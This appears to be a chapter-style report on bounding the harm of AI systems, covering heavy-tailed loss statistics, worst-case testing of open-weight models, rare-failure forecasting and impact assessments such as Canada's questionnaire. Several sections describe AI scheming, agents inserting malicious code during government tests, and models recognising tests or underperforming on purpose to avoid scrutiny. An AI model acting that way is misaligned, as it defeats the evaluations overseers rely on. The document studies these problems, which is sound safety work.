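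In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, the model scored so highly on many of the most concrete tests that they could no longer measure its limits. The company had to rely more on performance trends, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. It acknowledged that its judgements of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments", and that it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. It was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

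The threat may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. Axios called the model widely hyped and reported Graham's remark that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, so the company did not cancel a launch. The most striking figures came from Anthropic, which sells the model. A count of vulnerabilities also does not measure the financial damage or deaths they would cause, because an attacker still needs a target, a motive and a way past other defences, and the victim may install a fix first. In 2024, a group including Narayanan and Kapoor judged that openly available models' ability to find vulnerabilities added little risk.

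They also report that security specialists generally think the world is safer when everyone has offensive tools than when only attackers do. On that view, restricting access has a drawback, because a small software company outside the group of 40 has to wait while its larger competitors repair their products. This objection is stronger once attackers have comparable models from elsewhere.

The size of the danger is more uncertain than the ability itself. The makers of the affected software can check whether a demonstration attack crashes the machine. The 2024 judgement concerned much weaker models. It is harder to say how much damage a general release in April would have done, and nobody will find out because access was restricted.

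Anthropic originally planned to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards for them, which it would refine on its less powerful Opus models. By November 2026 it had comparable models on general sale. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Because the products share a model, nobody can tell from their architecture, size or training data which could do more harm. That depends on their safeguards and customers, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But Anthropic would not have needed two products if the model had been less capable.

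### Why past losses do not reveal the largest one

If the design doesn't reveal the worst case, an assessor might look at the record of past accidents instead. Insurers do this successfully for car crashes. Repair bills vary, but no single crash costs as much as all the others in the country combined, so a few thousand claims give a good idea of next year's total.

Some losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare and very large events account for much of the total. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss m and an exponent a, and the probability that a loss exceeds some amount x is (m/x)ᵃ. A smaller exponent makes very large losses more common. The mean loss is

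a·m ÷ (a − 1)

if a is greater than 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. The table compares two exponents that produce similar losses most of the time.

| | a = 2 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all losses are below | 1.4m | 1.9m |
| Mean loss | 2m | 11m |
| Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000m | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of expected losses from events above 1,000m | 0.1% | 50% |
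| Typical largest loss in 100 events | 12m | 92m |
| Typical largest loss in 1,000 events | 38m | 745m |

Let m be $1 million. If an agency has recorded 100 losses from the second distribution, most will be between $1 million and $2 million, and the largest will typically be about $92 million. There is a 95 per cent chance that none exceeded $1 billion, yet losses above $1 billion account for half of the expected losses. The average of the recorded losses will therefore usually underestimate the expected loss, and the largest recorded loss will be far below the worst case. With 1,000 recorded losses, the typical largest loss is eight times as high, although each event is no more dangerous than before.

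Fitting the curve to the data is better than averaging, but it still leaves the mean loss very uncertain. With 100 events and a true exponent of 1.1, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so a 95 per cent range runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.3. The mean loss is about $4 million if the exponent is 1.3 and infinite if it is 0.9. The agency would need data on four times as many accidents to halve the standard error.

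This calculation assumes that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, which is hard to check because a departure from it would show up in the largest events, and those are few. There is also no agreed exponent for AI incidents. The public record covers few years and depends on what victims notice and journalists report. Many of the harms have no natural price, and whatever price an analyst chooses affects the exponent.

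The harm from cyberattacks may have a heavy tail because so many organisations use the same software. An attack through a flaw in the Linux kernel could stop at one server or spread to a large share of the world's servers, and the larger attack takes little extra effort. Errors in a widely used model can similarly be repeated wherever the model is used.

Past losses also come from older systems. A complete record of AI-assisted cyberattacks up to January 2026 would have included none that used a model able to find tens of thousands of unknown flaws, because no such model was in use. AI systems change too quickly to safely assume that next year's losses will resemble this year's, as an insurer can with car crashes.

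Real losses are finite, so an infinite mean indicates that the average depends heavily on the largest possible loss. With an exponent of 0.9 and a minimum of $1 million, the mean loss is about $9 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, and about $48 million if losses can reach $100 trillion. For the fraud tool, the number of claims sets a realistic limit. Neither the specification nor the accident record gives a limit for a general-purpose model, so an assessor has to look for one by testing the model.

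## Testing for an upper bound on harm

An assessor can set an upper bound on a model's harm without knowing what millions of people will ask of it, which predicting the actual harm would require. The assessor assumes a capable and hostile user, measures the most the system can do for that user, and argues that the actual harm will be no worse. Lift inspectors similarly load the car with more weight than it is allowed to carry, instead of predicting who will ride in it.

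A test of a general-purpose model directly shows only that the model can do at least as much as it did in the test. To conclude that it can do no more, the assessor must make four assumptions.

| Assumption about | What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | No real attacker has more money, computing power or data than the one in the test | A government or a large company retrains the model |
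| Skill | The testers get as much out of the model as any attacker could | An attacker knows a trick that the testers don't |
| Time | Nobody finds a better method while the bound is supposed to hold | Someone publishes a better harness a year after release |
| Tests | A model that scores badly could not do the harm | The tests leave out a dangerous task, or the model underperforms on purpose |

Harder tests make these assumptions safer, but the tests can also do damage. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during UK government tests in the summer of 2026.

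### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model called gpt-oss-120b. Attackers could retrain the published model, so testing only the released version would have revealed little about the worst case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to build the most dangerous versions it could, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept both private.

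The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to imitate a skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but who they assumed could not train a comparable model from scratch. For comparison they used o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its *Preparedness Framework* calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

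The biology version scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and beat it by one point on the remaining test. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. The cybersecurity version did no better than o3 on any test, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints. The extra training barely improved the hacking scores, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. An internal OpenAI committee concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company released it.

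This is much better evidence for an upper bound than a test of the released model. Few real attackers have OpenAI's training system, and the other methods the researchers tried for cybersecurity added no more than four percentage points. But the researchers acknowledge that they may still have fallen short of the model's maximum, because their training data was limited and their harnesses were simple. They also estimate that 367 attempts per problem would raise the success rate on professional-level hacking puzzles to 75 per cent. That many attempts could be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but much less practical for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

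OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its test results inconsistently. It presents the biology tests as a measure of the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warns that the hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because a better harness could raise the scores. That warning applies to any test of what a model can do, including the biology tests.

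### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before the release. One of them was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. It reports that the approval process led to only one material edit, which removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper and did not change METR's conclusions. OpenAI also restricted the review to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days.

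METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine, but METR's own table counts eight as implemented. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. Outside reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined, for example, to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in every test. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little further gain from doing it in the rest. That may be right, but a claim about the most a model can do is weaker if testers stopped early.

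METR considers one urgent request only partly met, the request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it decides by a holistic process. When METR asked again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

The missing thresholds matter because the argument depends on o3 being safely below High. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, in which a model must find errors in laboratory procedures. o3 also fell short of the experts on a newer, similar test. If High requires a model to beat the experts on all of these tests, o3 was below it, but perhaps not by much. Outsiders who don't know the threshold cannot tell how much room the comparison leaves for error.

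METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the new weights. The start-up may mean no harm, but an attacker with little money could start from its improved version. A limit on each attacker's budget therefore does not limit what attackers can do if they can build on other people's work.

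### Harm or the increase in harm

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other models whose weights anyone could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as gpt-oss, so they concluded that the release added little risk. They did not give the other models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates what gpt-oss adds, which makes their conclusion safer.

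This kind of comparison limits only the increase in harm. If existing models already allow an attacker to do harm H, and the new one allows H + Δ, evidence that Δ is small does not show how large H is. Small increases also add up. Ten releases that each score two points higher than the last raise the level by 20 points, although no single step looks large. Wallace and colleagues make the same point, and advise developers who publish weights to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

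The result of a comparison can also change even if the model being tested stays the same. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored a few points lower on SecureBio's tests. Two stronger open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out during the work. OpenAI then found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The increase in risk had become smaller because the other available models were stronger.

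The comparison with o3 is closer to an absolute bound, because o3 has a rating on a scale of danger. But the rating measures ability, and the same ability can do more harm in a model whose weights are public. People use o3 through OpenAI's service, so the company can monitor them and cut off their access, but it can't do either to people who run gpt-oss on their own computers. The rating also dates from 2025. Eight months after the gpt-oss release, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, so a finding that the best models were poor hackers was soon out of date.

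### What 10,000 clean tests show

The gpt-oss study asked what an attacker could make a model do. A provider also needs to know how often a model will fail in ordinary use, and here statistics can give a bound. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

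(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.0003. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day allowed at 100 million uses |
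|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.00000001 | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the provider would need 300 million tests without a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

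The welfare agency is better placed to put an upper bound on harm. Suppose it runs 10,000 old claims through its fraud tool to check for one grave fault, attaching one household's record to another's payment, and finds no cases. With a million claims a year, the upper bound is 300 cases a year. The agency also knows roughly the most harm each case could do, because the fault stops one household's payments. For a general-purpose model, a limit on the number of failures does not limit the harm, because one of the 30,000 failures that its bound allows could be far worse than all the others together.

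The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the graders catch every failure. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions asked 100 times each, and the question largely determines whether the model fails, the tester has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 0.03. If the graders miss half of all failures, the bound doubles. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the measured rate by the number of uses, and recalculates the total for each definition of failure.

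The tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts the failures. Across several models in the GPT-5 series, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as large. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 500 times.

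### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test that finds no failures can still provide evidence of how likely a model is to fail. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply one time in a million if asked repeatedly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

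For each test query, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability p that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores. Under fairly general mathematical conditions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. The researchers fit this line and extend it to rarer queries.

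Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The figures below are invented, but follow the method's formula.

| Rarity of the query | Probability that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | Forecast |

In this example, each tenfold increase in rarity replaces the probability of failure with its square root. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails about 18 per cent of the time.

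Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the single worst query were that accurate. These forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

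These are good results for a forecast, but the forecasts are too often low to serve as upper bounds. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34 per cent of the time, whereas a 95 per cent upper bound should be too low no more than 5 per cent of the time.

The study covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a factor of 10,000 on the first day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and did not include attackers who adapt to the model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later found a similar method reliable on 309 harmful requests, each rephrased 25 times. However, the paper split these queries at random into test and deployment sets, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both, which would make the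 forecast easier.

The forecast has failed on real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic in a public collection and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

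Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The highest scores must continue along the line, and the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 10,000 is in a language in which the model's safety training works badly, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them, and the other prompts may provide no information about how the model behaves in that language. A better way of drawing the line would not solve this problem, so they propose training the model to make its rare failures follow the pattern of its common ones. In two artificial settings this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but on the toxic prompts the typical factor was only 3.3.

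Testers can instead search directly for the worst failure by trying many variations of a prompt and keeping those that bring the model closest to it. As *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains, such a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove the model is safe, because testers may have missed the prompts that would cause one.

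### The argument that Gemini could not scheme

So far the hostile party has been a user, but it could also be the model. *Scheming* is a model's covert pursuit of aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four months of working time examining this safety case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

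The safety case argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and also had situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the setting in which it operates. DeepMind tested Gemini for both and concluded that it did not have the abilities it would need. This approach avoids the harder task of proving that the model has no hostile aims. The reviewers praise the argument as unusually explicit, but find that it omits information needed to judge the conclusion.

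The safety case does not define severe harm. Another DeepMind paper describes it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether a model that could cause a $500 million loss would contradict the claim. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

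It is also unclear whether "the model" in this argument includes the tools, memory and other software connected to it, and whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or throughout Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Gmail and Android. A model that helps a few researchers write code has a very different worst case from one that can change the software on billions of phones.

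The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update passed through the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything. The reviewers' other main example is weaker, because the 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million, less than half of their own threshold. The CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but it doesn't show that Google's oversight would miss one.

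Barrett and colleagues find moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that its tests brought out the model's full abilities.

Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers worked mostly from public documents and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or published it as research. They judged it by the standards for a decision, which is harsh if it was research. DeepMind had also listed weaknesses in its own argument and applied it only to Gemini's immediate successors within four months. The missing definition of severe harm is a problem either way, because readers need to know what an upper bound limits.

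### When a model recognises a test

Every bound in this section depends on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use. A language model that can distinguish the two might not, because training could teach it to act differently in situations that look like tests. This could happen even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. A fraud-detection tool that adds up fifty facts about a household doesn't have this problem, because it processes test claims and real claims the same way.

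If a model detects that it is being tested, the results can be distorted, whether the test measures behaviour or ability. The model might behave well because someone seems to be checking. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills because, as *Evaluation Awareness* from the policy research institute IAPS suggests, a high score could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. The score would then understate the model's ability and could not serve as an upper bound on it.

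Test recognition can greatly weaken the bound given by the 3/n rule. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 95 per cent of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 500 are evidence about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.0003 to 0.006, which allows 600,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no bound on failures in real use.

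Current models are good at telling tests from real conversations when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. But the study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model might not consider the question unprompted.

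The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that misbehaved more, and said less often that it was being tested, after researchers altered it, but adds that questions remain about what caused what. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

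A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting how often it mentions being tested can miss cases. Good behaviour in a realistic test is also inconclusive. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But the AI Security Institute, which ran the study, warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might miss this.

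More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled traditional tests, such as coding benchmarks, as tests almost 100 per cent of the time. It gave the same label to 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones, so it could hardly tell those two apart. But replayed conversations mostly contain everyday requests. To learn what a model would do with a rare opportunity to cause a disaster, testers usually have to invent the situation, which makes the test easier to recognise.

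## How impact assessments try to limit the uncertainty

An impact assessment changes the conditions under which a system is actually used, whereas testing measures what the system does under conditions the testers choose. An assessment seldom predicts the worst case, but it can rule out some bad outcomes by committing an organisation to one use, a known group of people, a set of safeguards and a review date.

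Suppose the welfare agency lets its fraud tool stop payments automatically, on any benefit, with no time limit. The worst case is much milder if the agency instead uses the tool on one benefit for six months, with an official reading each file. The difference comes from the agency's promise to restrict its use of the tool, not from any new knowledge about the software, so the assessment limits harm only as far as the agency keeps that promise.

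### What an assessment fixes in advance

Procedures differ in detail but tend to follow a similar order. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a template for legislators, begins with screening to determine whether a system needs an assessment. It then covers scoping, an expert audit, publication, repetition of the assessment, and complaints.

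The assessor starts by defining what the system may be used for. For example, if an agency states that a tool will rank housing-benefit claims so that officials can choose which files to read, it would need a new assessment before using the score to stop a payment or lending the tool to the asylum office.

The assessor then identifies the people affected. The agency expects about 10,000 wrong flags a year, but it may not know how many of the wrongly flagged households could manage for a month without the payment. A survey of a few hundred claimants would cheaply give a rough answer, which would improve the estimate of how severe the harm is more than a more precise error rate would.

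The assessment next considers safeguards, some of which limit harm much more firmly than others. A weekly cap on flags, for example, is more dependable than review by tired officials. The agency could program its payment system, which is separate from the tool, to accept no more than 500 flags a week. The system would then accept at most 26,000 of the 200,000 flags that the faulty update produces in a year, and an appeals office that clears 500 cases a week could keep up even if everyone appealed.

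Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose officials catch 80 per cent of the 10,000 wrong flags, so that 2,000 households wrongly lose their payments. If an emergency fund reaches 90 per cent of them within a week, 200 households a year go without money for longer. If officials catch only 40 per cent of the wrong flags, 600 households do. The agency has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and it can't do so from an assessment that lists safeguards without estimating how much harm they fail to prevent.

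A named person should make the decision, sign it and be accountable for it. The signature is most useful if that person could refuse to sign, which usually rules out the manager who bought the tool.

The last step is to say what will trigger a new assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives federal departments examples of changes that require one, such as upgrading a system's analytical abilities, changing the population it affects or using it for another service. It exempts security patches, routine maintenance and retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions. But an agency may not learn that retraining had a significant effect until after the flags have gone out, so it should add measurable triggers, such as a 20 per cent rise in weekly flags or a jump in successful appeals.

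### The fraud tool in Canada's questionnaire

Canada has turned these steps into a points system called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. If the welfare agency were a Canadian federal department, its fraud tool would have to go through the assessment, because the guide covers systems that score clients even when an official makes the final decision. The rules apply to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays several large benefits, is exempt under its founding law.

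A department answers the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publishes the final result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The maximum scores below are real, but the fraud tool's scores are invented.

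| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Fraud tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients | 22 | 12 |
| System | Who built it, what it does, who is accountable | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, explainability, use of protected characteristics | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The field it belongs to, such as health or social assistance | 8 | 1 |
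| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and so on | 52 | 31 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security, bias | 55 | 22 |
| Total | | 169 | 84 |

Two of the impact questions correspond closely to the UN criterion of whether a harm can be undone. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of both. A department must choose whether the decision's impacts are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and whether they are likely to be brief, last some months, last years or be perpetual. A further question covers the effect on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

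This example assumes that such four-option answers score from 1 point for the mildest to 4 for the most severe. The agency's first draft rates the impacts as reversible because it can always repay the money. The draft scores 84 points, or 49.7 per cent of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level II, "moderate impact". A housing charity then shows the agency that some families lost their tenancies after earlier errors. The agency changes that one answer to irreversible, and the score rises to 87 points, or 51.5 per cent, which is Level III, "high impact".

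Safeguards can reverse the change, because a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 of 77) may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score.

| Answer on reversibility | Risk score | Level with 61 mitigation points | Level with 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 84 | II (49.7%) | II (42.2%) |
| Irreversible | 87 | III (51.5%) | II (43.8%) |

A single mitigation point can therefore cancel the effect of learning that families lose their homes. Keeping a better log of software changes might earn that point, and it is worthwhile, but it does not help a family that has already moved out. Yet going from 0 to 61 mitigation points does not change the level.

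The questionnaire also deals badly with uncertainty. The Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. An agency that never asked what happened to wrongly flagged families would record the impacts as reversible and stay at Level II, while an agency that investigated would move up to Level III and take on more duties. Makers of medical devices instead start by assuming that their software will fail. Canada could reverse the incentive by giving an unknown answer the highest score until the department finds out.

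The weighting of the questions also affects a system's level. A system with the gravest possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points, or 31 per cent of the total, and would need about 35 more from other questions to reach Level III. Data questions alone can add more points than impact questions. Under the UN principles, an impact can be severe because of its gravity alone, but a Canadian department adds points for gravity to points for network connections and multiple data sources. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from such tools can create additional risk through errors and misinterpretation, especially where documentation is poor.

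### What each level requires

The level determines how much a department must do before it can start using a system. The table lists the main duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
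| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval from above the programme | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada revised the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The duties in the table also appear in its draft for that revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). At Levels I and II, the draft added a role for staff, who would check the system's quality and be able to override it.

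In the example, the three points for irreversibility determine whether the tool may stop a family's income without an official making the decision, and whether the head of the department must approve the tool. Once the department has its level, only a new assessment can lower it; carrying out the required duties does not.

### A completed assessment

Real answers can be much less careful than the invented ones. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool for unemployment insurance. Officials have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about an old claim, and about 300,000 such cases arise each year. The tool predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so the department can close the cases where it expects no change and send the others to officials.

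The department scored the tool at 30 points, Level I, using an older version of the questionnaire. The worst case it described was the tool marking a case as "no change" when the person is owed a higher benefit. It reported that the tool identifies unchanged claims correctly 90 per cent of the time. If that means one in ten closed cases is wrong, every 100,000 closures would include 10,000 people whose benefit should have gone up or down. Yet the department rated the likely effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" and did not estimate how much an underpaid claimant would lose.

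The department used the same paragraph, word for word, to explain three ratings: how reversible the impacts were, how they affected rights, and how they affected equality and dignity. The paragraph describes how the tool will reduce the backlog and mentions none of those subjects. The department consulted nobody outside government and said that its clients were not particularly vulnerable. At Level I, no independent expert had to review these answers before the tool went into use.

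As safeguards, officials spot-checked random cases that the tool had marked as unchanged, and anyone who asked about their file got a full recalculation. The random checks matter more, because people who do not know they are owed money have little reason to ask. The low rating may be right if most underpayments are a few dollars, but the published answers do not establish whether it is.

The levels are also hard to compare across years. Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* placed a similar tool at Level II with only 27 points. The later tool had more points but fewer duties. Because the level depends on the percentage of available points, the later questionnaire must have had a higher maximum. This is a reason to read the answers as well as the level.

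### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate each risk separately instead of adding up points. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gives government agencies a *Risk consequence guidance table* that describes eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and barriers to public services, at five levels from insignificant to severe. For example, limited discrimination against a small number of people counts as minor, while pervasive discrimination that causes severe harm across much of the population counts as severe.

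These descriptions combine how badly people suffer with how many suffer. If the fraud tool costs 40 families their homes, one assessor could call the harm minor because few people are affected, while another could call it major, two levels higher, because the damage lasts. The table also includes damage to the government's reputation, and lists a minister losing confidence in the agency as one sign of a severe case. A scandal that hurt nobody could therefore receive a higher rating than a serious harm that nobody noticed. The UN guide avoids this by separating risks to people from risks to the organisation.

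A risk matrix combines a scale of consequences like this one with a scale of likelihood. Assessors place each risk in a cell of the grid, and the cell's colour or label sets the risk's priority. The method is quick, and people without statistical training can take part. But Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

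A grid with four cells can show this. Suppose a likelihood counts as high if it is 50 per cent or more, and a harm counts as high if it affects at least 500 households. A risk that is high on both scales is rated high, one that is high on only one scale is rated medium, and one that is low on both is rated low. The faults below are invented, but they follow a pattern taken from Cox.

| Fault | Likelihood | Households harmed | Expected number harmed | Rating |
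|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads seasonal wages | 65% | 100 | 65 | Medium |
| Confuses people with similar names | 37.5% | 375 | 141 | Low |

The second fault harms more households if it happens, and more than twice as many on average, but the matrix ranks it below the first. An agency that worked down the list by colour would fix the wrong fault first, whether it prioritises expected harm or severity.

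A finer grid makes such mistakes smaller but doesn't remove them. If an assessor plots likelihood against harm, risks with the same expected harm lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix are rectangles. Some cells therefore contain risks of very different sizes, and some risks are rated below smaller ones in a neighbouring cell. Cox found that the problem is worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms grave. In such cases, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many safety problems have this pattern of harms, including most of those in AI.

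The top severity level also causes problems when losses are heavy-tailed, because it has no ceiling. A failure that ruins a region and one that ruins a country would both be rated "severe". An assessor can avoid most of these errors by recording the estimates behind each rating, with their ranges, and using the matrix only as an index to them.

### Who must assess, and who can refuse

Canada's Treasury Board can refuse to approve a Level IV system. Few of the other rules give anyone outside the organisation a similar power.

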